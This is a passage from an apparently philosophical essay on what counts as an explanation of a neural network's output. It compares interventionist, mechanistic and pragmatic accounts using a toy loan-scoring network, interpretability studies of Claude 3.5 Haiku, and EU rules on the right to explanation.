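Buijsman's account does not appeal to causes, so it needs another reason why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. Baron and colleagues suggest that a changed input determines the output, while more than one input could produce a changed output. For example, the applicant could have got her loan with an income of 7 or with a debt of 3. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this openness disappears once people fill in enough detail. Buijsman agrees, and adds that software can already find the closest input that would give a desired output. There may be only one such input if "closest" is defined exactly.

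He instead bases the direction of explanation on the order in which a computer runs the program. Every computer that runs the loan network must calculate h1 and h2 before the score, and overwriting the score afterwards does not change them. The explanation therefore follows the direction of causation in these physical runs, even though the network itself has no causes.

Some explanations have no such order to rely on. Suppose a bank wants its network to treat two groups equally in three ways. It should approve the same share of each group, the same share of those who would repay, and the same share of those who would not. If r is the share of a group who would repay, t the share of these whom the network approves, and f the share of the others whom it approves, then:

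approval rate = r·t + (1 − r)·f

If t and f are the same for both groups but r differs, the approval rates must differ too, unless t equals f, in which case the network can't tell good borrowers from bad. This explains why no useful network meets all three demands, whatever computer runs it. Buijsman accepts that explanations like this one must get their direction from somewhere else.

Woodward proposes a way to decide which of two related facts explains the other without relying on the order of calculation. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler showed that no walk could cross each bridge in Königsberg exactly once, because of how the bridges connected the parts of the city. This layout explains the impossibility mathematically, and the builders' decisions caused the layout, so whether such a walk is possible varies with those decisions. If the impossibility also explained the layout, the layout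 would have two separate explanations that varied together by coincidence. Similarly, an applicant's employer sets her income, and her score varies with what the employer pays. If the score explained the income, the link between the score and what the employer pays would be a coincidence. Woodward presents this as a reasonable default rather than a proof, since one fact can sometimes have both a causal and a mathematical explanation.

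### The program on the bank's computer

The obvious reply to Buijsman is that the program was run on a physical machine. The applicant wants to know why the bank's system refused her, and that refusal happened on a particular computer on a particular day. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, for interventionists, an explanation of a computation is causal if it correctly describes how the outputs vary under interventions on the inputs.

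Buijsman grants that the chip contains causal processes, but thinks that people who ask for explanations of AI want to understand the function. This may be true of engineers. But if a memory fault makes the computer refuse an applicant whose correct score is 1, the fault explains the refusal and nothing about the function does. Even without a fault, the function yields a decision only because the computer works properly. There is a mathematical explanation of why an income of 5 and a debt of 4 give −2, but the explanation of the refusal is causal because the refusal was an event.

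This reply does not make explanation trivial in the way Páez feared. Pointing at the computer is not enough, because an explanation must state a generalisation and correctly say what the output would be in the changed cases.

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects causal accounts of large networks for another reason. He argues that a deep network has so many interconnected units that nobody can change one without disturbing the rest, so the interventions Woodward requires are impossible. He is wrong about the program, because the engineer can set h2 to 0 without changing h1, and she could do the same to one unit among millions. Later units would respond, but an intervention is supposed to have effects. Grimsley's claim that people cannot take in the pattern of dependence among so many units is more plausible.

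### What a report of dependence must contain

A method for reporting dependence must meet the same requirements whether the dependence is causal or mathematical. It must specify which input it changes and by how much, what it holds fixed, and which other output it compares with the actual one. The network itself must give the stated result when run on the changed input, since a simplified copy may respond differently.

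Changing inputs one at a time is not always enough. The applicant with an income of 0 and a debt of 6 fails on either figure alone, so a method that tried only single changes would count neither figure as relevant to the decision. The method must change both together, while still treating birth month as irrelevant.

A method that scores each input must also specify what change the score represents. A score of 0.8 for debt gives the applicant nothing to check. Anyone with access to the network can test the claim that one unit less debt would raise her output score by 3, and in her case the claim is true. The explanation must also give the range over which this holds, because removing a second unit would add only 1.

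## The view that an explanation must show the internal mechanism

The interventionists' questions about an applicant's income and debt concern only the network's inputs and outputs. Supporters of mechanistic explanation think that no amount of this information is enough to explain an output, because networks that work differently inside can give the same output for every input. In their view, an explanation must identify the parts that produced the output and describe how they interacted.

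### Two networks with the same scores

Suppose another bank has a network with three hidden units:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2)

g3 = max(0, 3 − x2)

s = g1 − 2·g2 − 2·g3 + 5

The unit g1 computes the same value as h1 in the original network. Debts are never negative, so g2 equals the debt, x2, and g3 is the amount by which the debt falls short of 3. For debts of 3 or more, g3 is 0 and the score is g1 − 2·x2 + 5, which equals the original formula, h1 − 2·(x2 − 3) − 1. For debts below 3, the penalties from g2 and g3 add up to 6, so the score is g1 − 1, which also matches the original network.

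The applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 therefore scores 1 − 8 − 0 + 5 = −2 here too. She would need an income of 7 at either bank. Any other statement about inputs and outputs that is true of one network is also true of the other.

Switching off h2, the original network's unit for high debt, gets the applicant her loan, as in the engineer's what-if question. The three-unit network has no such unit. Its only unit with a threshold of 3 is g3, and switching that off changes nothing for her because it is already at 0. Switching off g2 would get her the loan, but g2 responds to all debt, so switching it off would also approve someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 2, whose refusal in the original network does not depend on h2.

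The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair or adjust the network. Suppose both banks decide that debt should count as high only above 4, and their engineers change the 3 in the hidden layer to a 4. The original network becomes more lenient, since h2 drops to 0 for our applicant and she gets the loan. The three-unit network becomes stricter, since her score stays at −2 and everyone with a debt of 3 or less loses two points.

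The applicant has no use for this information unless someone edits the network. A network's inputs and outputs don't determine how it works, but it doesn't follow that everyone who asks about an output needs to know how the network works.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Researchers who study the insides of networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for explanations that meet four conditions.

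The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself. It leaves out a chatbot's other software, which picks words and may run searches.

The explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but it fails this condition because there is no aether. An account that mentions a high-debt unit meets the condition for the original loan network but not for the three-unit one, which has no such unit.

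On this view, an explanation must be causal-mechanistic, which for Ayonrinde and Jaburi means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" does not meet this requirement because, although it mentions only real things, it leaves out the steps between the tungsten and the weight.

The explanation must also be falsifiable. An engineer can test the claim that h2 is what keeps our applicant from getting a loan by switching h2 off. If the claim is true, she will then get the loan.

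The ontic condition is the hardest to apply to large networks because nobody can see a concept inside one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. On this test, a pattern of activity represents Texas, for example, if it carries information about whether the input concerns Texas, the network uses that information, and inserting the pattern while the network processes a different input can make the network treat that input as if it concerned Texas.

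An explanation that meets all four conditions may still be a poor one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, the same two researchers list virtues for choosing between valid explanations, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, simplicity, and success with new data. Another comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who wants explanations to be hard to vary. *Evaluating Explanations* turns this into a formula. If E is an explanation, it is hard to vary when no small edit to it would increase

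log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation that survives only because its author keeps adding exceptions does badly by this measure.

These virtues can't replace looking inside the network. Someone who sees only the three-unit network's scores and prefers the simplest account that fits them will probably conclude that the network has two hidden units, one of which detects high debt. That account would be false, even though it would be simple, accurate and successful with new applicants.

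Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes a method, borrowed from philosophers of biology, that researchers can use to look for mechanisms in a neural network. They first break the network's task into smaller jobs (decomposition), then find the parts that do each job (localisation). They may also build a working model from what they have learned (recomposition).

Rabiza's main example is a study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of how an image classifier, InceptionV1, detects curves. They found that early units respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine lines into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this plan. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did, which shows that the plan works and leaves out nothing essential. But matching responses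 alone can't show that two networks work the same way, as the two loan networks illustrate. The stronger evidence that the trained network follows the plan is that Cammarata and colleagues derived the plan from that network's connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the model's internal computations to find out how it produced the answer.

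They used a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of the units would be unreadable. The researchers instead trained a second network to imitate the layers that process information at each position in the text. Its units are called features. Training penalises this network for having many features active at once, so many of them respond to something people can recognise. For Haiku, the researchers used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average word or word fragment. They labelled a feature by reading passages that activated it.

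The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between its values and Haiku's. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

They then draw what they call an attribution graph, with an arrow from each active feature to the features it influences. The strength of an arrow is

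activity of the source × weight of the connection

and the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total before its threshold applies. The same sum works for the loan networks. In the original one, our applicant's score receives +1 from h1 and −2 from h2, plus the constant −1. In the three-unit one, it receives +1 from g1, −8 from g2 and nothing from g3, plus the constant 5. Both sums come to −2, but the graphs look quite different.

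A graph for a language model can have millions of arrows even when the prompt is short. Software removes the least influential features, typically leaving a tenth of all the features and losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and "name a capital" features together activate features that promote the word "Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", which look like the memorised shortcut. The graph therefore supports both hypotheses, with the two routes working in parallel.

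### Testing the graph

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing values in Haiku itself. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the results.

Two suppression experiments gave results that match the graph. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

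In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Haiku's output was "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the memorised shortcut, swapping these features should not have produced the capital of California. The swap also meets Harding's condition about misplaced patterns, so there is good reason to think the "California" features represent California.

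These tests have some weaknesses. The researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which they never take in normal use, rather than setting them to zero. Setting h2 to −1 in the loan network would similarly show which way the unit pushes the score, but not what happens when the network runs undisturbed. Some swaps also needed stronger interventions than others, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. The technique guarantees some of the internal effects in advance, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers.

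Later researchers have found the same steps in other models. Anthropic released tools for drawing such graphs and has used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found a very similar route from city to state to capital in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. People interpreted the graphs by hand in all of that work. *ADAG* automates the grouping and labelling, and tests this on questions about state capitals.

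*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses another of the graphs for Haiku to judge whether the model understands a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. In the graph, her symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and these features lead to the model's suggestion of what to ask her next. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the leading suggestion changed to asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. Haiku's suggestion alone would not have shown that it depended on a diagnosis the model hadn't mentioned.

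### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they say the share is hard to measure precisely.

One common reason the method fails is that it does not explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph shows little more than that the answer "B" came from option B. It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on the attention patterns that the method holds fixed.

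Error terms cause other failures. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Error terms made up nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

The substitute may also reach the right values in the wrong way. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a substitute for an 18-layer test model without error terms, its most likely next word matched the original's on only half of the prompts. They also checked whether influence in the graph predicted the effects of switching off features in the original. The correlation was good but far from perfect, at 0.72. When they made the same change in both the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. An account of a long chain of steps is therefore less trustworthy than an account of each step.

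Better tools may fix much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a worse possibility, that networks use "alien concepts", which no person could understand however well they were explained. They hope that people can understand all the important concepts, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, but they offer no argument for it. If the conjecture is false, some outputs have mechanisms that nobody could ever describe in terms people understand.

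### Whether a network has a mechanism at all

Páez thinks the approach rests on an analogy. In Wesley Salmon's theory, causal processes transmit physical quantities such as energy, whereas a network's units only pass on numbers. Páez accepts that the computer's circuits contain real causes, but sees no way to match them with the network's mathematical operations. He adds, citing the philosopher Juan Durán, that each run of a program may use different physical components. He concludes that there is "no genuine mechanism to speak of".

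Rabiza concedes that a description of a network leaves out the hardware, while strict mechanists want every relevant part and activity described, including the physical ones. Rabiza calls such a description a mechanism sketch, a term from the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver. It specifies what the parts must do but not what they are made of. Engineers can run the same network on different chips, as long as each chip can distinguish the necessary values and process them in the right order. The missing physical detail makes no difference to most questions about an output.

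Páez is right that multiplication transmits no energy. But his claim that nobody can match circuits with operations is hard to reconcile with ordinary programming. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, they overwrote particular numbers in a running computer, and the computer then produced a different word. They could not have done this without a reliable link between the stored values and the steps of the computation. Another run would store those numbers in different places, but the mechanism would be the same, just as an engine works the same way after someone replaces its spark plugs.

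### More than one mechanism for the same output

A more serious problem for mechanists is that they may find too many mechanisms. The two loan networks produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, and researchers can tell them apart by looking inside. But researchers who look inside a single network can still disagree about which mechanism it uses.

*Evaluating Explanations* describes such a case. Two teams, led by Bilal Chughtai and Dashiell Stander, studied networks that had learned group operations, which are mathematical operations such as combining two shuffles of a deck of cards into one. Each team produced a seemingly valid explanation of the same network, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues pointed out the conflict and approached the problem with compact proofs, which favor descriptions that fit the network closely.

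The choice of tool can also change the mechanism that researchers find. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they imitated each layer separately, the graph contained a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. When they let each feature contribute to all later layers, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The collapsed graph is much easier to read, but it is wrong about how the original model works if that model really does repeat and strengthen the idea of Copenhagen from layer to layer.

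The features vary too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Larger imitations split the concept more finely. Whether Haiku contains a part for saying "during" therefore depends partly on the size of the imitation.

Researchers often try to settle such disputes with causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a simple account matches a network. They assign each variable in the account to a group of values in the network and specify how to translate between them. The account passes if changing a variable in it always has the same effect as making the translated change in the network.

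The test depends heavily on which translations are allowed. Suppose someone claims that the original loan network compares an applicant's income with a minimum income, and that the debt input stores this minimum in code. A debt of 3 stands for a minimum of 4, a debt of 4 for 7, and a debt of 5 for 10. To test the claim on our applicant, we set the minimum to 4 by changing her debt to 3. If the claim is right, the network should approve her, because her income of 5 is more than 4. It does, with a score of 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. Every other test of this kind also succeeds. Yet the network never calculates a minimum income, which is calculated only in the translation. With no limit on translations, people could credit a network with steps that it does not perform.

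One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as multiplying by one number and adding another. This rules out the code above, which follows one rule for debts up to 3 and another for larger debts. But the code would still pass if we tested only applicants with debts of 3 or more, for whom the minimum is three times the debt minus 5. A limit on translations is also an assumption about how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that popular methods of finding features make such assumptions, for example that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the network's activity.

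They nevertheless hold that every network has a single true explanation of its behaviour, which researchers' accounts match more or less closely. They support this with an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things like electrons. It would be a miracle if physics made such good predictions and electrons did not exist. Similarly, it would be a miracle if an account predicted a network's activity at every layer, including after interventions, and yet was badly wrong.

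This is a good reason to trust an account that passes demanding tests, but it doesn't show that only one account could pass them. The exact record of a computation is unique, but people want something shorter, and there are many ways to shorten it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Accounts at different scales can all be true, as long as they don't contradict each other. The two explanations of the group operations network did contradict each other, so at least one was wrong, though both had looked valid.

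### Mechanisms without laws

Hempel would have accepted the explanation that a metal rod expanded because someone heated it and all metals expand when heated. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, this explanation cites a law without giving the mechanism. The mechanistic explanation is that the atoms in a hot rod vibrate more and so take up more space on average.

The two views therefore disagree about which explanations of a network are adequate. The minimum-income rule is true of both loan networks, and together with the applicant's figures it entails that her application is refused. That is enough for a deductive-nomological explanation, although neither network follows the rule's steps. A mechanist would say the rule explains what the banks require but not how either network reached its decision.

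The Dallas graph has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It mentions no law and concerns a single prompt. The simplified graph doesn't entail "Austin", because the researchers removed features and left attention unexplained. The complete graph, which includes every error term, allows an exact calculation of the output. Hempel's conditions would allow the error terms as premises, since they are true and the calculation needs them. A mechanist would consider them gaps in the explanation, because nobody knows what they represent.

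Requiring a mechanism also rules out two of the bad deductions that Hempel's conditions allow. The deduction that uses birth month fails because no path leads from birth month to the score, and the clerk's deduction fails because it reverses the order of the network's steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi still see a role for laws. *Evaluating Explanations* rates explanations based on circuits, which are groups of connected parts, as poor at unifying different behaviours and appealing to general principles. It compares cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved. Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B both use Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but researchers have no law from which they could have predicted this.

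## The view that an explanation must produce understanding

A valid deduction or an accurate diagram of a network's mechanism can fail to help anyone who reads it. Supporters of pragmatic accounts judge an explanation by whether it helps the person who asked for it. In their view, the same true statements can explain an output to an engineer but not to a loan applicant.

### Theory, fact and context

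For Hempel, whether an argument explains a fact depends only on the argument and the fact. Van Fraassen thinks explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context.

In the loan example, the theory is a description of the network, and the fact is that the network refused the applicant. The context is the reason for asking, such as her wish to apply again or an engineer's suspicion that the hidden layer contains a mistake.

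One worry is that context could make anything relevant. An applicant who believes in astrology may ask what her birth month had to do with the refusal, and the bank does refuse everyone born in March with her income and debt. A pragmatist can reply that her interests only select among the factors the output depends on, and her birth month isn't one of them, so it had nothing to do with the refusal.

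Van Fraassen's wider view of science, constructive empiricism, also affects what an explanation has to get right. He thinks scientists aim for theories that fit everything people can observe, and that they can accept a theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things. If two theories fit equally well, it is rational to choose the more useful one. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, applies this view to classifiers. They look for a theory of a classifier that agrees with every output seen so far, predicts new outputs well enough for the user, and can be revised after an unexpected output.

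Their algorithm describes a classifier with boxes. Each box gives a range for every important input and the output for cases within those ranges. Suppose the bank has refused someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, and someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 2. The algorithm can join these cases into one box, in which the bank refuses anyone with an income from 2 to 5 and a debt from 2 to 4. Then an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 gets a loan. She falls inside the box, so the algorithm replaces it with a separate box for each of the three people until further cases allow it to join some of them.

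The boxes describe when the bank refuses people, but not how the network reaches its decisions. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that rules can match a classifier's outputs without reflecting its reasoning. They therefore choose which inputs may be used in each box with a feature attribution method, which scores how much each input mattered. This shows that they wanted the boxes to reflect the network's reasoning as well as to be useful and fit its outputs, but the boxes can be trusted only as far as the attribution method can.

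### Understanding as an ability

Páez thinks researchers should stop trying to define "explanation" for AI. He argues that the traditional accounts fail for neural networks. Researchers could instead stipulate a definition, which he finds arbitrary, or keep a theory of explanation but drop its truth requirement. He prefers to allow many kinds of explanation and ask only whether each one helps people understand the system. He would rename the field "understandable AI", and he thinks it hardly matters whether people call a list of rules or a set of examples an explanation.

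His proposal needs an account of understanding. Hempel distrusted the notion because he considered understanding a psychological state, and people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Páez draws on philosophers who instead treat understanding as an ability. De Regt imagines a student who correctly answers that the planet is warming because of extra carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. She knows the cause, but she doesn't understand the warming unless she also grasps how the gas produces it, which requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

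Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that people understand something if they can correctly infer what would have happened in other circumstances, what a change would do, and how to get a result they want. The loan applicant understands her refusal if she can work out that an income of 7 or paying off one unit of debt would have been enough for approval, and that a different birth month would have made no difference. If she can only repeat that her score was −2, she doesn't understand the refusal.

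These are the same what-if questions Woodward asks, but he wants the explanation to contain the answers, while Kuorikoski and Ylikoski want the person to be able to give them. The full list of a large network's weights contains every answer, but hardly anyone who read it could give any of them, so it would produce almost no understanding.

On this view, an explanation must do more than help someone get the outcome they want once. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed an influential method of explaining decisions by showing which changes to the inputs would alter them, wanted explanations to help people "act rather than merely understand". An applicant who knows only that she needs an income of 7 can find a better-paid job and succeed. Páez would say she knows how to change the output but not why it changes.

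The standards for understanding also vary. De Regt points out that in the 17th century, scientists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After the success of Newton's theory of gravitation, they accepted action at a distance. Páez concludes that there is no single benchmark for understanding a network either. An engineer can show understanding by repairing it, and a loan applicant by improving her chances of approval. Someone who games the system also shows understanding, so banks have a reason to limit how well they explain their networks.

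### Why Páez gives up factivity

Páez rejects factivity, the requirement that everything in an explanation be true. He disagrees on this point with Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who have a similar requirement for understanding. In their view, if someone gives wrong answers to what-if questions, that counts against the claim that she understands.

One of his reasons is that many what-if statements are impossible to check. We can't rerun the last century with less carbon dioxide, for example. We accept claims about what would have happened because they follow from a theory or a causal model, and nobody can confirm a theory beyond all doubt. He follows De Regt in asking only that the theory be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence.

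This reason is weak for networks, because someone with access can find out what the bank would have decided about an income of 7 by entering a 7 and running the program. What-if questions about the applicant's life are harder to answer. A second job might raise her income but also require her to borrow money for a car, and running the network won't reveal that.

Páez's practical reason is better. The simplified models that people can use are false, at least in places, so a strict truth requirement would rule out the most helpful explanations. He calls such models "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Scientists often use idealised models, and Páez thinks a simplified model of a network, known as a surrogate model, is acceptable if it behaves like the network in the respects that interest the user. Users can also reason about other cases with it, for instance by following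 a branch of a small decision tree that leads to a different output.

As an example, he cites work by Benjamin Letham and colleagues, who produced short lists of if-then rules for estimating a patient's risk of stroke. The lists were as simple as the scoring systems doctors already use, and nearly as accurate as far more complicated models. But because the lists predicted strokes rather than the outputs of another model, they don't show that a short list can approximate a complicated model, though they are good evidence that doctors may not need one.

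### True enough for what?

The loan network is small enough to show what a simplification costs. Take the rule of thumb that the bank requires an income of at least twice the debt. If incomes and debts are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations, and the rule gives the wrong decision for only five of them:

| Income | Debt | Rule of thumb | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approve | refuse |
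| 3 | 2 | refuse | approve |
| 4 | 3 | refuse | approve |
| 5 | 3 | refuse | approve |
| 7 | 4 | refuse | approve |

The rule is right about 96% of the time and is much easier to remember than the network's formulas. Four of its five mistakes are on the cautious side, so someone who follows it will almost never apply and be turned down.

Two of the five mistakes matter most for our applicant, though. The rule overstates the income she needs, and it implies that with her income of 5 she must reduce her debt to 2, when 3 would be enough. If she reduces it to 2, she will get the loan but pay off twice as much debt as necessary. The rule is true enough for someone who wants a rough idea of her chances, but not for someone who wants the cheapest way to get approved.

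A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to show that a simplification is good. A surrogate model's errors tend to lie near the boundary between approval and refusal, and people who have just missed approval are the most likely to act on an explanation. A bank could fix this by saying where the rule fails. "You need about twice your debt, and sometimes a little less" is vaguer than the original rule, but it is true for everyone except an applicant with no income and no debt.

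### Brief explanations that predict

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* also defends incomplete explanations. He argues that an explanation meant to help people judge whether a decision was justified often needs only to be brief and to predict what the system will do at a rate well above chance. It need not be complete or match the steps of the computation.

He starts from how people explain their own decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not what happened in the members' brains. The considerations might be a belief that tall buildings would spoil the parks and a wish to protect them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and keep doing so if it helps us predict what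 it will do. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer, whose next move is much easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by following its code or circuits.

Zerilli thinks the same stance works for networks. He treats a network that scores prisoners for parole as if it had beliefs about which facts are associated with reoffending and the goal of scoring prisoners accordingly, though he doesn't claim that it literally believes anything. Because the network replaces a human official, he sees no reason to demand a deeper explanation from it than from the official, unless something about the case calls for one.

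Without the brevity condition, the full computation would count as an explanation, even though its detail would hide the reasons. The prediction condition guards against reasons made up after the fact. If a bank says it refused an applicant because of her debt, we should be able to predict that it will refuse similar applicants with similar debts. If it doesn't refuse them, debt was probably not the reason.

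A well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. This brief explanation is enough to let someone dismiss the classifications as unjustified without knowing any of the network's weights.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need more. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system usually have to know how it works. A correct reason can also be baffling, as when one system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely explanation was that doctors treated asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, but no detail of the system's calculations would have revealed that. People needed facts about the hospital to judge whether the system's recommendations were sound.

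The comparison with human officials sets a low standard. Zerilli grants that it may be impossible to measure how well people's stated reasons match their real motives. We accept this because we can't do better with people. The bank can run the same case through its network a thousand times in seconds with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a proposal to the council.

### When a false story satisfies people

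If an explanation only has to produce understanding, a false story that satisfies people might seem to qualify. When the clerk told the applicant that the bank dislikes risk, the explanation was easy to grasp, and she may have left feeling that she understood.

People are easily satisfied by explanations. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, highlighting words in a text made people trust a system's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people trust predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining the explanation. It also notes that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with cultural background.

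Supporters of the ability view can fairly reply that they are asking for an ability, not a feeling of satisfaction. Ylikoski says that we evaluate someone's understanding by checking whether she can perform to a set standard, not by guessing at what is in her head. The applicant who heard that the bank dislikes risk would wrongly predict that a guarantor will help, so she has not understood the refusal, however satisfied she feels.

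How many false explanations this view excludes depends on how understanding is tested. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose false highlights look sensible only when its answer is right. Its users would pass a test that asked them to spot wrong answers, but would fail one that asked how deleting a highlighted word would change the answer.

Zerilli discusses a more realistic case, in which a parole network uses age and criminal history but has no information about race, and an explanation gives race as the reason for a high score. Race may be correlated with the other two, so the explanation could predict many scores correctly. Zerilli calls it misleading in some measure but still valuable if it predicts accurately, because it draws attention to a pattern that may result from discrimination. But for two prisoners of different races with the same age and record, the explanation predicts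 different scores, while the network gives both the same score. The statement "People of this race tend to get higher scores" would have drawn attention to the same pattern without being false.

A harder test lets fewer false explanations pass. If people can use an explanation to predict the output for any input, including unusual ones, then what it implies about the network's outputs must be true. The explanation is then grounded, and the pragmatist's test has restored much of the truth requirement. But the test can't show that an explanation is faithful, because networks as different as the two banks' can give identical outputs. An engineer's test would have to include changes to the network itself.

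### What public bodies mean by "meaningful"

Public bodies that ask for meaningful explanations still require accuracy, unlike Páez. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, first asks only that a system supply some evidence or reasons for its outputs, even if these are incorrect or unintelligible. The second principle is that the intended audience understand the explanation, and the third is that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth is that the system operate only where its designers intended and where it is confident enough, so a bird classifier should not name a species when shown an apple.

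NIST treats understanding and accuracy separately because an explanation can have either without the other. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish an accurate explanation from an accurate decision, since a system can explain correctly how it reached a wrong answer. They allow the level of detail to vary with the audience. A neuroscience professor describes a new finding differently to a colleague, a student and friends, and a simple version can be good enough even though it leaves out a lot. This allows omissions, but it is less clear that it allows falsehoods such as the rule of thumb about twice the debt.

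In the case of CK, who had been refused a contract by a mobile operator, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right to "meaningful information" under EU data protection law in light of its purpose, which is to let people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so a complex formula or a list of every step does not satisfy the law. A company also can't refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated.

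The Court also said the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. The loan applicant's bank might therefore satisfy the law by telling her what it would have decided if her income or debts had been different. This is close to what Woodward asks of an explanation, and it requires no account of hidden units. But the Court did not say that national courts must accept such an answer.

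The explanation must also concern the result that led to the decision. The Court said that if the favourable score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK was not the one that led to the refusal, the company had to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable score.

CK could hardly check any of this herself. The expert in her case had wanted the company to disclose a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could compare them with her own. The Court ruled that if a company objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore have to confirm that an explanation is true, even though the applicant must be able to understand it. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever trade secrets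 were at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, for a clear and meaningful explanation. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

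It is uncertain whether a loan applicant can already use this right. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act, keeping its general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponing the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those sections now start to apply on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk in the sense Article 86 requires. The applicant's right under data protection law does not depend on these dates.

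### Can people predict a network from its explanations?

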